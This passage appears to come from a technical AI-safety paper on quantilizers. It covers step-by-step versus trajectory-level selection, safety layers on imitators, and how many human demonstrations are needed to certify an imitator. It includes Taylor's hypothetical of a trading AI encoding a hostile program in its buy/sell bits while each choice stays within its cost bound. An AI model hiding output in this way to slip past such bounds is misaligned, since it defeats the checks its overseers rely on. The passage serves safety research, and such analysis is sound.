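| 10 | 0.0001 | 11,111 |

No trajectory costs more than 1, so the separate bound is vacuous from six steps on.

An example shows that this problem is real and not just the result of a loose proof. Suppose that at each of the first five steps, people take the top-ranked action a tenth of the time, and that choosing it every time leads to a particular state. People reach that state once in 100,000 trajectories, so an imitator whose average error at step six is 10⁻⁶ can have an error of 0.1 there. Suppose all of this error falls on a harmful action that people never take and that the utility function ranks first. A step-by-step quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes the top-ranked action at each of the first five steps and reaches the rare state, where the harmful action fills the top tenth of the imitator's distribution. It therefore does harm on every run. The imitator does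 harm once in a million runs, so quantilizing whole trajectories with the same q would raise the chance to at most one in 100,000.

The low-probability situation is back, except that now the agent's own choices lead it there.

Quantilizing step by step is reasonable if each selection is mild. With q = 0.794 at each of ten steps, the ten factors of 1/q multiply to 10, the same as for one selection with q = 0.1. The imitation term is then about 4 × 10⁻⁵. But the agent can discard only about the worst fifth of its options at each step, and if there are a hundred steps, it can discard only about 2% at each.

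### Whether costs add up

Taylor illustrated the difference with two independent games. In each game the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and gains that much utility. The base distribution is uniform, and q is one eighth. If the agent quantilizes each game separately, both numbers lie between 0.875 and 1. If it quantilizes the pair, it picks uniformly from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5.

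Suppose harm occurs only when both numbers are at least 0.875, which happens once in 64 draws from the base. Separate quantilizing makes harm certain, so its cost is 64 times that of the base. Quantilizing the pair causes harm one time in eight, so its cost is 8 times that of the base. This method is safer but gives up some utility, with an average total of about 1.67, compared with 1.875 for separate quantilizing and 1 for the base.

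The multiplier of 64 requires a cost that comes from the combination of choices. If the cost of the pair were the sum of the two numbers' costs, the usual bound would apply to each game, and quantilizing separately would multiply the total by at most 8. This smaller multiplier makes it tempting to assume that costs are additive.

In Taylor's next example, a trading AI decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share of Google, and each choice has probability one half under the base distribution. Another computer happens to record the decisions as bits, 0 for a purchase and 1 for a sale, and after a million bits it runs the file as a program. The AI could time its sales to spell out the code of a hostile AI without ever making a decision more than twice as likely as it is under the base distribution. A designer who assumed additive costs would conclude that the AI costs at most twice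 as much as random trading, but random trading would produce that file with probability only 2^−1,000,000.

Taylor noted that an AI that quantilizes each minute independently would not write such a program, and thought that independent quantilizing is usually not dangerous. The example counts against the assumption, because the program-writing AI would also be acceptable under it.

Additive costs are not enough when one step affects the next; the games also have to be independent. In the six-step example above, the costs add up over steps because all the harm comes from the final action, yet the step-by-step quantilizer still does harm every time.

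### Changing an imitator after training

A quantilizer changes how a trained imitator acts, which can take the imitator into states where it never learned what people do. Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, analysed another such change, a safety layer that replaces any action it classes as unsafe with a safe one.

In their example, a human driver keeps a constant distance from the car in front. The imitator occasionally speeds up by mistake and gets dangerously close, but it has learned to recover. If the designer adds the safety layer only after training, the layer blocks the dangerous approach, and the only action left is to move onto the side strip. The imitator has no data on how to return from the strip, so it stays there permanently.

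If the imitator makes its mistake once in 4,000 steps, its time-averaged behaviour is within 10⁻³ of the driver's in total variation. Over 1,000 steps, it spends an average of 0.75 steps away from the driver's position without the safety layer and about 115 with it. Geiger and Straehle proved more generally that the gap in total cost can be at least a constant times the smaller of εH² and H. The cost here counts departures from the driver's behaviour, not crashes, which the layer does prevent.

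They also proved an upper limit of 4εH²/ν on the gap, where ν is the probability of the rarest state that the demonstrator visits and each step costs at most 1. A small average error can be a large error in a rare state, which is why the limit is divided by ν, just as ε is divided by p in ε/p. If the imitator instead trains with the safety layer in place and still gets within ε of the driver, the gap is at most 2εH.

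In their test on recorded highway driving, the average displacement from the human driver's path was 0.59 to 0.60 with the layer added after training and 0.57 to 0.60 with it present during training. The difference was slight, but the comparisons covered only four seconds of driving, which leaves little time for errors to compound.

A similar remedy for step-by-step quantilizers is to collect human responses in the states that the quantilizer itself reaches. Foster and colleagues describe an established method of this kind, DAgger, in which the learner acts and an expert labels each state the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken. If the imitator's error averages at most ε₂ per step on the quantilizer's own states, replacing one step at a time shows that the imitation error adds at most Hε₂/q to the cost of an ideal step-by-step quantilizer with the same rankings. For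 ε₂ = 10⁻⁶, q = 0.1 and ten steps, this bound is again 10⁻⁴.

A step-by-step quantilizer may be dangerous even if its imitator is perfect, because its cost bound over H steps is h/qᴴ. With q = 0.1 and ten steps, a harm that people cause once in ten billion trajectories could become a certainty.

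## How many demonstrations a test of the imitator needs

Every bound so far takes ε as given. In practice, the designer has to judge whether ε is small enough, using the trained imitator and human demonstrations held out from its training. This is a problem in distribution testing, a branch of statistics and theoretical computer science that studies how many samples it takes to check a property of an unknown distribution. Its main results show how the number of demonstrations m must grow with the number of possible actions k and with 1/ε.

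These results leave out constant factors. "Order √k/ε²" means that some fixed multiple of √k/ε² demonstrations is enough and some smaller multiple is too few. We set the constants to 1 in the numbers below unless a calculation supplies them, so those numbers show only the scale. We also assume that the demonstrations are independent and that a test may give the wrong answer up to a third of the time.

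### When the designer can read off the imitator's probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to any text, so the designer can often compute γ̂(a) for any action a. The human distribution γ is then the only unknown, and testing whether it equals γ̂ is called identity testing. The test must accept if γ = γ̂ and reject if the two are at least ε apart. If the distance is above 0 but below ε, the test may do either.

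Paninski, in *A coincidence-based test for uniformity given very sparsely-sampled discrete data*, proved that order √k/ε² samples are both necessary and sufficient when the known distribution is uniform. Valiant and Valiant, in *An Automatic Inequality Prover and Instance Optimal Identity Testing*, proved that the same order is enough for any known distribution over k outcomes. Their test counts how many times X(a) each action occurs among the m demonstrations, which should be about mγ̂(a) if people match the imitator. It then computes

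Σ [(X(a) − mγ̂(a))² − X(a)] / γ̂(a)^(2/3)

and rejects if the sum is too large. Subtracting X(a) removes the part of the squared gap that chance alone would produce, so the sum averages about zero for a perfect imitator. Pearson's chi-squared test, which dates from 1900, divides by γ̂(a) instead. That gives very rare actions so much weight that the test can need more samples than learning the whole distribution would. Valiant and Valiant leave the rarest actions out of the sum, along with the single most likely one, and separately check how often the rarest actions occur in total.

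For k = 10¹² and ε = 10⁻³, identity testing takes on the order of 10¹² demonstrations. Learning γ to the same accuracy takes on the order of k/ε², or 10¹⁸, so confirming a match takes about a millionth as many demonstrations as learning what people do.

When situations vary, k must be the number of situation-action pairs. Knowing how often each situation occurs doesn't help in the worst case, because the hardest errors to detect can shift probability between two actions in the same situation.

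### Where the √k comes from

When demonstrations are spread evenly over k actions, they usually start to repeat after about √k demonstrations, just as two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday even though a year has 365 days. Paninski's lower bound uses a case in which only repeats carry information.

Suppose the imitator chooses uniformly among k actions. Sort the actions into pairs, and toss a coin for each pair. People take one action of the pair with probability (1 + 2ε)/k and the other with probability (1 − 2ε)/k, and the coin decides which is which. Every probability is off by 2ε/k, so the total variation distance is ε. (Papers that measure the ℓ1 distance, which is twice as large, write the factors as 1 ± ε.)

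The designer doesn't know how the coins fell. If every demonstration comes from a different pair, the record is exactly as likely under these people as under the imitator, because each observed action had an equal chance of being the favoured one. Repeated actions are slightly more likely under these people. Two demonstrations show the same action with probability (1 + 4ε²)/k, compared with 1/k if people match the imitator.

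A sample of m demonstrations contains about m²/2 pairs, so with a perfect imitator the number of coincidences averages m²/(2k), with a standard deviation of about m/√(2k). The nudges raise the average by 2ε²m²/k, which equals the standard deviation when m is about 0.35√k/ε². This gives the √k/ε² rate. For k = 10¹² and ε = 10⁻³, m is about 350 billion. With a perfect imitator, that many demonstrations contain about 62 billion coincidences on average, with a standard deviation of about 250,000, and the nudges add about another 250,000.

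### When the imitator can only be sampled

For some imitators, the designer can't compute the probability of an answer. If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, that probability is a sum over every line of reasoning that might lead to the answer, which has far too many terms to compute. The designer can still draw as many answers from the model as the computing budget allows and compare them with the human ones. This is closeness testing, in which both distributions are unknown.

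Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, showed that it takes order

max{k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), √k/ε²}

samples from each distribution. The two terms are equal when ε is about k^(−1/4). Below that, closeness testing costs no more than identity testing, up to constants. Above it, the first term is larger.

The extra samples are needed because common actions produce many coincidences in both sets of samples, which can hide a difference among the rare actions. A designer who knows γ̂ can remove this noise by splitting each common action into several artificial copies and assigning each demonstration of it to a copy at random. Splitting both distributions in the same way leaves the distance between them unchanged and makes the imitator's distribution nearly flat. When γ̂ is unknown, the designer has to use samples to find out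 which actions are common.

Diakonikolas and Kane (2016), in *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions*, built their tests on this splitting, and it explains what extra imitator samples are worth. With M samples from the imitator, the designer can find and split the actions whose probability is well above 1/M. The number of human demonstrations needed is then of order

max{k/(√M·ε²), √k/ε²}.

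A hundredfold increase in M cuts the first term by a factor of ten. Once M reaches about k, the two terms are equal, and further imitator samples don't reduce the number of demonstrations needed. For k = 10¹⁸ and ε = 10⁻³, unlimited sampling of the imitator reduces the number of human demonstrations needed from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁵.

Greater confidence requires few extra samples by comparison. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability*, found the best possible rates for a test that fails with probability at most δ. When k is large, the √k/ε² term grows only with the square root of log(1/δ), and the other term grows with the cube root of log(1/δ). Repeating a test and taking the majority answer is simpler, but it multiplies the number of samples by log(1/δ) itself.

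### An imitator that is nearly right

No trained model matches people exactly, so even a good imitator isn't guaranteed to pass an identity test. The test still rejects imitators with an error of ε or more, so this doesn't make it unsafe. But it may also reject an imitator with a tenth of that error, and this becomes more likely as demonstrations accumulate. A designer who wants a usable agent needs tolerant testing, which must accept any imitator with an error up to α and reject any with an error of ε or more.

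Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, worked out the cost for almost every combination of α and ε. Identity testing with tolerance takes at least order

√k/ε² + (k/log k) · max{α/ε², (α/ε²)²}

samples, and the same expression without the division by log k is enough. They state the result in ℓ1 distance. To convert it, we put 2α and 2ε in place of their two distances, which divides the first term by 4 and the second by 2 or 4. The order doesn't change. The lower bound holds when ε is below a fixed constant, and their algorithm also needs α to be at most a fixed fraction of ε. When the imitator can only be sampled, the term k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) is added as before.

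Setting α = ε/2 is realistic for a designer who hopes to get an imitator somewhat below the limit. The second term is then of order k/(ε² log k). The table compares the tests for ε = 10⁻³, using natural logarithms.

| Possible actions k | Identity | Closeness | Tolerant | Learning γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10⁹ | 10⁹ | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹² |
| 10¹² | 10¹² | 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁸ |
| 10³⁰ | 10²¹ | 10²⁴ | 10³⁴ | 10³⁶ |

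The tolerant test needs fewer demonstrations than learning γ from scratch, but only by a logarithmic factor. A designer with slightly more demonstrations than the test needs could tabulate how often people take each action and use the table as the imitator.

The test needs fewer demonstrations when the imitator is better, because it can then tolerate less error. If k = 10¹², ε = 10⁻³ and the test only has to accept errors up to α = 10⁻⁴, then α/ε² = 100 and the lower bound is about 4 × 10¹⁴ demonstrations. Canonne and colleagues showed that α can be as large as the smaller of 1/√k and ε/k^(1/4) while the number of demonstrations needed stays of order √k/ε². In this example that limit on α is 10⁻⁶, a thousandth of the error the test has to catch. For k = 10³⁰ it is 10⁻¹⁵.

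Tolerating small errors takes more demonstrations because small and large errors can produce the same pattern of repeats. The proof uses two families of distributions, one close to uniform and one far from it, whose probabilities have the same average, average square, average cube and so on, up to a power of order log k. Actions repeated in two, three or more demonstrations are then about equally common in both families, and a test cannot tell the families apart until some actions have occurred about log k times.

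High confidence takes few extra samples here too. *New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions* (2025) gives a tolerant test that needs order (k + log(1/δ))/ε² samples for a failure probability of δ. With a million possible actions, k is a million, and reducing δ to one in a billion adds only about 21 to it.

### Counting bits instead of actions

For a page of text, k is astronomically large, but most strings of letters have almost no chance of appearing. Valiant and Valiant therefore gave a bound that depends on the known distribution itself. Up to constants, both in ε and in the number of samples, an identity test needs

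max{1/ε, ‖γ̂‖/ε²}, where ‖γ̂‖ = (Σ γ̂(a)^(2/3))^(3/2),

and the sum leaves out the most likely action and the rarest ones, up to a total probability of order ε. The quantity ‖γ̂‖ is the 2/3-quasinorm of γ̂. For a uniform distribution without the omissions it is exactly √k, and for any other distribution over k actions it is smaller.

Suppose the imitator gives one reply 99% of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among 10¹² others. The common reply drops out, and the others contribute 0.01 × √(10¹²) = 10⁴. The test then needs on the order of 10⁴/ε² demonstrations instead of 10⁶/ε². If ε were well above 0.01, the rare replies would also drop out, leaving only the 1/ε term.

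The quasinorm has a simple reading in terms of entropy. Hangleiter, Kliesch and colleagues (2018), in *Sample complexity of device-independently certified "quantum supremacy"*, define the Rényi entropy of order a as a/(1 − a) times the base-2 logarithm of the corresponding norm. For a = 2/3 the factor is 2. If E is this entropy in bits, then E = 2 log₂‖γ̂‖, so

‖γ̂‖ = 2^(E/2).

An identity test of an imitator with E bits of entropy therefore takes about 2^(E/2)/ε² demonstrations. This many are always enough, up to a constant factor, and usually necessary, except for distributions in which most of the quasinorm comes from the omitted actions.

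If answers carry 100 bits of entropy, as much as 100 tosses of a fair coin, the test needs about 2⁵⁰/ε² demonstrations, and every two additional bits double that number. For ε = 10⁻³, it needs about 10²¹ demonstrations, which would take eight billion people about 4,000 years at one demonstration per person per second.

Hangleiter and colleagues met the same barrier when they asked how to confirm that a quantum computer samples from the right distribution. They showed that, for the main proposed experiments, the number of outputs needed grows exponentially with the size of the device because the target distribution is so flat. This holds even if the tester has a full description of that distribution and unlimited computing power. A uniform distribution over as many outcomes is just as hard to certify, though it is trivial to sample from.

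Their inequalities also give a lower bound that depends only on ε and p₀, the probability of the imitator's most likely action. When both are small, the test needs at least on the order of 1/(√p₀·ε²) demonstrations. If the imitator's most likely page has probability 10⁻²⁰, the test needs at least on the order of 10¹⁰/ε² demonstrations.

A designer who can only sample the imitator may need even more demonstrations. *Local minimax rates for closeness testing of discrete distributions* (2019) found that closeness testing is substantially harder than identity testing in a wide range of cases, when the rates take the shape of the distributions into account.

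Testing one step at a time doesn't avoid the exponential if people's action at each step can depend on all their earlier ones. Ten independent steps with 10 bits each carry 100 bits in total, and testing each step alone takes only about 2⁵/ε₁² demonstrations for an error of ε₁. But if the tenth action can depend on the previous nine, the situation at step ten includes those nine actions, and the pairs of situation and action again carry 100 bits.

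The saving is available if each choice depends directly on only a few others. *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* (Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright, 2017) cites earlier work by Daskalakis and Pan on Bayesian networks, which have this structure. If two such networks differ overall, some small group of variables also differs measurably, and the number of samples needed to detect the difference grows only about linearly with the number of variables. To use this result, the designer would need grounds for believing that human behaviour has this structure, as well as the imitator's.

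*Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* (2025) studies distributions over strings of any length, such as text, a setting it describes as having received very little attention. It uses conditional sampling, in which a tester can ask for a draw restricted to a chosen set of outcomes. This can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. One way to restrict the draw is to ask people to continue a text from a given opening. Asking them to choose from a short list is riskier, because seeing the list may change what they would do.

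### Are the hard cases dangerous?

Paninski's nudges are hard to detect, but they do almost no harm. In that example every action has γ(a) ≥ (1 − 2ε)/k, so the imitator's probability is at most 1/(1 − 2ε) times the human one. The cap on a quantilizer's probabilities then gives

expected cost ≤ h/(q(1 − 2ε)).

With h = 10⁻⁵, q = 0.01 and ε = 10⁻³, the bound rises from 0.001 to 0.001002, compared with 0.101 under the general bound. The result also holds for costs with no upper limit. So the √k/ε² lower bound doesn't by itself show that certifying an imitator as safe is hard, because the errors used to prove that lower bound barely raise a quantilizer's cost bound.

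The dangerous errors put probability on actions that people never take. To see how hard these errors are to detect, suppose again that the imitator chooses uniformly among k actions. People either do the same, or avoid a set S of εk actions and choose uniformly among the rest. The designer doesn't know S, so we draw it at random. If people avoid S, the distance between γ and γ̂ is exactly ε. If the actions in S are also the harmful ones and the utility function ranks them first, the imitator is the earlier worst case with its error spread over many actions, so a quantilizer again does harm with probability min(1, ε/q).

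The following calculation uses a standard method, but it is not a published result about quantilizers. Let L be the probability of a record of m demonstrations if people avoid a random S, divided by its probability if they match the imitator. If people do match the imitator, L averages 1. If its variance in that case is small, L is close to 1 for nearly every record, and no test can reliably tell the two cases apart. A test that is right two thirds of the time in both cases requires a variance of at least 4/9.

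The variance is the average of L² minus 1. L is itself an average over S, so L² is an average over two independently drawn sets, S and S′. One demonstration contributes a factor of

1 + (|S ∩ S′|/k − ε²)/(1 − ε)²,

where |S ∩ S′| is the number of actions in both sets, and m demonstrations raise this factor to the power m. The overlap averages ε²k, which would make the factor exactly 1. It typically strays from this average by about ε√k, which changes the factor by about ε/√k. The m-th power therefore stays near 1 until m is of order √k/ε.

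To get a definite number, we can use a theorem of Hoeffding's that compares the overlap with a binomial variable. It gives

average of L² ≤ exp(0.72·ε²m²/((1 − ε)⁴k))

for m up to (1 − ε)²k. For ε ≤ 0.01 and k ≥ 1/ε², a successful test then needs at least

m ≈ 0.7√k/ε.

Counting coincidences, meaning pairs of demonstrations that agree, achieves this rate. When people avoid S, two demonstrations agree with probability 1/((1 − ε)k), which is about (1 + ε)/k. The expected number of extra coincidences equals one standard deviation when m is about √(2k)/ε. Detecting hidden harm therefore takes fewer demonstrations than detecting Paninski's nudges, by a factor of about 1/ε, but the number still grows as √k. For k = 10¹² and ε = 10⁻³, the lower bound for hidden harm is 700 million demonstrations, while detecting the nudges takes on the order of 10¹². For k = 10³⁰ and the same ε, the lower bound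 for hidden harm is 7 × 10¹⁷.

A designer who knows the utility ranking can narrow the search, because the quantilizer chooses only from the imitator's top fraction q. But the harmful actions may be scattered through that fraction. If people take actions from the top fraction as often as the imitator does but avoid a random S within it, the quantilizer still does harm with probability ε/q. The same calculation then gives about 0.7√(qk)/ε demonstrations, if ε is well below q and k ≥ q/ε². For q = 0.01, knowing the ranking reduces the number of demonstrations by a factor of ten.

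Even these figures assume that the imitator is otherwise perfect. Suppose people never avoid anything, but in each pair of actions they choose one with 1 + √ε times the imitator's probability and the other with 1 − √ε times. Two demonstrations then agree with probability (1 + ε)/k, about the same as when people avoid S. For ε = 10⁻³, harmless errors of about 3% in each probability produce as many extra coincidences as a hidden set of harmful actions. Counting coincidences among three demonstrations would distinguish the two cases, but these are rarer, and the number of demonstrations required grows as k^(2/3). Real imitators probably have errors of several percent on many actions, so 0.7√k/ε looks optimistic in practice.

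### A floor that holds for any number of actions

The test needs some demonstrations however small k is. Suppose the designer picks one action in advance and reads from the imitator that its probability is ε. If people take the action as often as the imitator does, the chance that none of m demonstrations contains it is (1 − ε)^m, which falls to 5% when m is about 3/ε. So if the action never appears, the designer needs about 3/ε demonstrations to conclude with 95% confidence that people take it less often than the imitator does.

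With ε = 10⁻³ that is 3,000 demonstrations, and with ε = 10⁻⁵ it is 300,000. A designer who knew that the action was harmful could forbid it, so the floor matters for actions that look acceptable but people avoid for reasons nobody has written down.

The lower bound holds however the error is spread across actions. If two distributions are ε apart in total variation, the coupling argument for best-of-n shows that the distributions of m independent draws from each are at most 1 − (1 − ε)^m apart. A test that is right 95% of the time under either distribution needs this distance to be at least 0.9, so m must be at least about 2.3/ε. The 1/ε term in Valiant and Valiant's bound expresses the same limit.

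If people could state their own probabilities, a test could get close to the floor for any k. It would draw actions from the imitator and look up how likely people are to take each one. The actions that the imitator makes too likely make up at least ε of its distribution, so about 3/ε draws would have a 95% chance of including one. *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data* (2014) shows that order 1/ε such queries are enough, and that even a tester who can also draw samples needs that many. Testing an imitator is hard largely because the tester can look up the model's probabilities but not people's.

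### Other measures of closeness and learned predictions

A test can be tolerant without the k/log k term if it measures the acceptable error differently. Daskalakis and colleagues gave identity tests that accept whenever

χ² = Σ (γ(a) − γ̂(a))²/γ̂(a) ≤ ε²/4

and reject when the total variation distance is at least ε, still with order √k/ε² demonstrations. If each human probability is within a factor of 1 ± ε/2 of the imitator's, this condition holds. The total variation distance can then be as large as ε/4, much more than the free tolerance that Canonne and colleagues found for errors of every kind.

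Even a small error can violate the condition if it is concentrated on a few actions. If the imitator gives probability β to a set of actions that people never take, those actions alone make χ² at least β. With ε = 10⁻³, the test guarantees acceptance only if β is at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. Actions that people take but the imitator almost never does can raise χ² even more. For example, an action with human probability 10⁻⁴ and imitator probability 10⁻⁸ adds about 1 to χ².

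Small changes in the measure can greatly change how many demonstrations the test needs. Daskalakis and colleagues showed that if the test must accept whenever the KL divergence is small, the number rises back to at least order k/log k. This is inconvenient because training by log loss reduces the KL divergence but can leave χ² large. Accepting a small χ² with fewer demonstrations also requires access to the imitator's probabilities. When the imitator can only be sampled, that test needs order k/log k demonstrations as well.

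Since 2024, researchers have also studied tests that start from a prediction of the unknown distribution, such as one from a generative model or historical data. *Optimal Prediction-Augmented Algorithms for Testing Independence of Distributions* (Aliakbarpour, Azizi and Stevens, 2026) describes how these work. The tester gets the prediction and a claimed limit α on its error, then accepts, rejects or reports that the prediction is inaccurate. If it accepts or rejects, it must be correct with high probability, however bad the prediction is. If the prediction's error is within α, the tester must usually accept or reject.

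They applied this to testing whether the parts of an outcome are independent, which is one kind of structure that would make human behaviour easier to test. With N possible outcomes in total and n_j possible values for part j, the test needs order

max{√N/ε², (n_j·N·α)^(1/3)/ε^(4/3)}

samples, using the part with the most values. A prediction with α = 10⁻³ cuts the second term to a tenth of its value at α = 1. The prediction helps by showing which outcomes are common, so that the test can split them before it counts coincidences. The first term doesn't depend on α, so even a perfect prediction leaves √N/ε².

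When the designer can read the imitator's probabilities, an identity test takes √k/ε² demonstrations. A second model of people that agrees exactly with the imitator doesn't reduce this number, because the test must still rule out that people are ε away from both models before it accepts.

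## Demonstrations needed to certify a given quantile

A quantilizer stays within its cost budget B if the imitator's error is at most s = qB − h, where h is the human cost. To use a particular q, a designer therefore has to test for an error of size s, and substituting s for ε in the testing bounds gives the number of demonstrations needed. The table below assumes that B = 0.01 and h is negligible, so s = q/100. It omits constant factors except the 3 in the floor, so the other entries show only the scale.

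| Test | Number of actions k | q = 0.1 (s = 10⁻³) | q = 0.01 (s = 10⁻⁴) | q = 0.001 (s = 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor, 3/s | any | 3 × 10³ | 3 × 10⁴ | 3 × 10⁵ |
| Hidden harm, √k/s | 10¹² | 10⁹ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹¹ |
| Hidden harm, √k/s | 2¹⁰⁰ | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁰ |
| Identity, √k/s² | 10¹² | 10¹² | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁶ |
| Identity, √k/s² | 2¹⁰⁰ | 10²¹ | 10²³ | 10²⁵ |
| Tolerant, k/(s² log k) | 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10²⁰ |
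| Tolerant, k/(s² log k) | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2 × 10³⁴ | 2 × 10³⁶ | 2 × 10³⁸ |

The two values of k correspond to about 40 bits and 100 bits of variety. English text carries roughly one bit per letter, so 100 bits is a sentence or two.

The hidden-harm rows assume an imitator that is perfect except for a scattered set of actions that people avoid. The tolerant rows assume an imitator with about half the allowed error, probably the most realistic case.

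Dividing q by 10 multiplies the first two kinds of entry by 10 and the other two by 100. Dividing the budget B by 10 has the same effect, since s = qB, so the entries for B = 0.001 are one column to the right of those for B = 0.01.

Knowing the utility ranking helps more as q shrinks. A search for hidden harm confined to the imitator's top fraction takes about √(qk)/s demonstrations, which equals √k/(B√q). For k = 10¹², that is 3 × 10⁸ demonstrations at q = 0.1, 10⁹ at q = 0.01 and 3 × 10⁹ at q = 0.001. Each tenfold cut in q only about triples the number needed.

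### The smallest q for a given number of demonstrations

Usually the designer has a fixed number of demonstrations m and wants to know which q they can support. Solving each bound for q, again with h negligible, gives

- floor: q ≥ 3/(mB);
- hidden harm: q ≥ √k/(mB);
- identity: q ≥ k^(1/4)/(B√m);
- tolerant: q ≥ √(k/(m log k))/B.

If the right-hand side is above 1, the demonstrations cannot certify any q at that budget, not even q = 1, which is the plain imitator. The next table uses B = 0.01 and k = 10¹².

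| Demonstrations m | Floor | Hidden harm | Identity | Tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | none | none | none |
| 10⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | none | none |
| 10¹² | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | none |

With a billion demonstrations, the hidden-harm bound allows q no smaller than about 0.1. An identity test on the same data can detect only errors above about 0.03, which is three times the error the budget allows for plain imitation.

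The number of demonstrations also limits k, the number of possible situation-action pairs. With a billion demonstrations and q = 0.1, the hidden-harm bound allows k = 10¹², but the identity bound allows only k = 10⁶, or about 20 bits. At q = 0.01, the identity bound allows k = 100, which is enough for only a very simple task.

Even a good imitator may fail an identity test. The algorithm of Canonne and colleagues doesn't require an error tolerance to be set in advance, and it accepts larger errors as demonstrations accumulate, but the tolerance grows slowly. For k = 10¹² and s = 10⁻³, going from 10¹² to 10¹⁶ demonstrations raises the guaranteed tolerance from about 10⁻⁶ to about 10⁻⁴, which is still only a tenth of the allowance.

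### Certifying the human cost

So far we have assumed that h is negligible, but a designer needs evidence for that too. If people do no harm in m independent demonstrations, then the same calculation that gives the floor shows that h is at most 3/m with 95% confidence.

At q = 0.01, h and the imitator's error can total at most qB = 10⁻⁴. The floor in the first table is 30,000 demonstrations, but 30,000 harmless demonstrations show only that h ≤ 10⁻⁴, which leaves no room for the imitator's error. To cover both terms, the designer needs 3/m + 3/m ≤ qB, so the floor doubles to 60,000. The same demonstrations can be used to bound both terms, but the chance that at least one of the bounds is wrong can then reach 10%.

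A single harmful demonstration raises the 95% limit on h from 3/m to about 4.7/m. With 60,000 demonstrations, that leaves about 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the imitator's error instead of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Even good demonstrators are likely to have such accidents. If the true h is 10⁻⁵ and each harm has cost 1, 300,000 demonstrations contain three harmful ones on average and have only a 5% chance of containing none.

Counting works only for harms that a reviewer can see, but the quantilizer's guarantee is most valuable for harms nobody has thought of. No number of demonstrations bounds h for those harms, so the designer has to trust the demonstrators.

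The measured harm rate, h, also depends on what people edit out of the recordings. The annotation tool described in *OpenCUA* (2025), a project on agents that operate ordinary computer programs, records people on their own computers and lets them review and edit each demonstration before they submit it. If people cut out their accidents, the harm rate in the submitted recordings will be lower than the rate at which people do harm. The designer can still use h if γ means "edited demonstrations" in both the training and the test, but h won't measure how often people do harm at work.

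### Keeping the test data out of training

The test needs demonstrations that the imitator wasn't trained on. An imitator that memorizes a billion demonstrations and replays one at random matches those demonstrations perfectly. But if people choose evenly among 10¹² actions, the imitator covers at most a thousandth of those actions, and its total variation distance from people's behavior is at least 0.999.

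These have to come out of the same supply as the training data. Holding back a tenth of the demonstrations makes the smallest certifiable q 10 times larger under the floor and hidden-harm bounds, and about 3 times larger under the identity bound.

Holding back individual recordings may not be enough. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the datasets used to train robots and found several such problems. One dataset comes in two file formats that contain the same 28,993 demonstrations, so a designer could accidentally train on one copy and test on the other. In another case, the held-out recordings came from the same robots and laboratories as the training recordings, so the test provided little evidence about performance in a new laboratory.

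The bounds also assume that demonstrations are independent, and a thousand recordings of one person are not. Ye and colleagues mention a dataset of 3,142 handwriting demonstrations from only 22 participants. That is enough demonstrations to meet the floor for q = 0.1, but if avoiding some action is a personal habit, the relevant sample size is the number of people. If all 22 avoid the action, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 13% of people would take it.

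Testing several imitators also takes more demonstrations. If a designer fixes J imitators in advance and tests them all on the same data, keeping the overall chance of error at 5% raises the 3 in the floor to ln(20J), which is 7.6 for a hundred imitators. If each test result guides the training of the next imitator, that correction is no longer enough, and the safest choice is to test each one on fresh demonstrations.

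### How small q needs to be

Certifying a small q takes many demonstrations, so the designer should first ask how much a small q would improve the agent. Best-of-n is subject to the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 1/n, and researchers have measured its benefits on many tasks.

*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) tested selection among repeated attempts on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. The agent attempted each task ten times. A model then summarized what each attempt did to the computer, and a judge compared the ten summaries and picked one. The success rate rose from 62.6% to 69.9% when the agent used OpenAI's GPT-5, and from 49.8% to 60.2% when it used the smaller GPT-5 Mini. If we treat n = 10 as q = 0.1, selecting from the top tenth raised the success rate by about 7 to 10 percentage points.

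This is the safer kind of selection because the agent chooses among whole trajectories, but all ten attempts must run somewhere the nine rejected ones can't do damage. If all ten ran for real, their total expected cost would be 10(h + ε), which equals the full bound for the selected attempt. *Agent Alpha* (2026) later reached 77.29% on OSWorld with a tree search that chooses among alternatives at many points within a task, so the cap for a single selection doesn't apply to it.

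The gain depends at least as much on the judge as on n. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues replaced their judge with one that scored each GPT-5 Mini attempt separately, best-of-ten reached only 50.4%, a gain of 0.6 points instead of 10.4. Best-of-ten multiplies the bound on hidden costs by ten with either judge.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) almost directly measures what a quantilizer would gain over its base at q = 0.01. A language model wrote 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, and the answers were ranked with reward models, which are models trained to score answers. The quantilizer's gain is the difference in accuracy between the top 1% of answers and answers in general. It was 5.4 percentage points with one reward model and 8.4 with another. When the first reward model scored the answers without the questions, in a different chat format, the top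 1% were 3.1 points less accurate than average.

Selection can do harm at a moderate q too. Gui and colleagues also examined 65 combinations of a task and a reward model. In six of them, all on a programming benchmark, the top eighth of answers were worse than average. For three of those six, the best n was 1, so a designer would gain nothing from setting q below 1. In these three, choosing the best of 32 programs lowered the share of correct ones by 8 to 17 percentage points.

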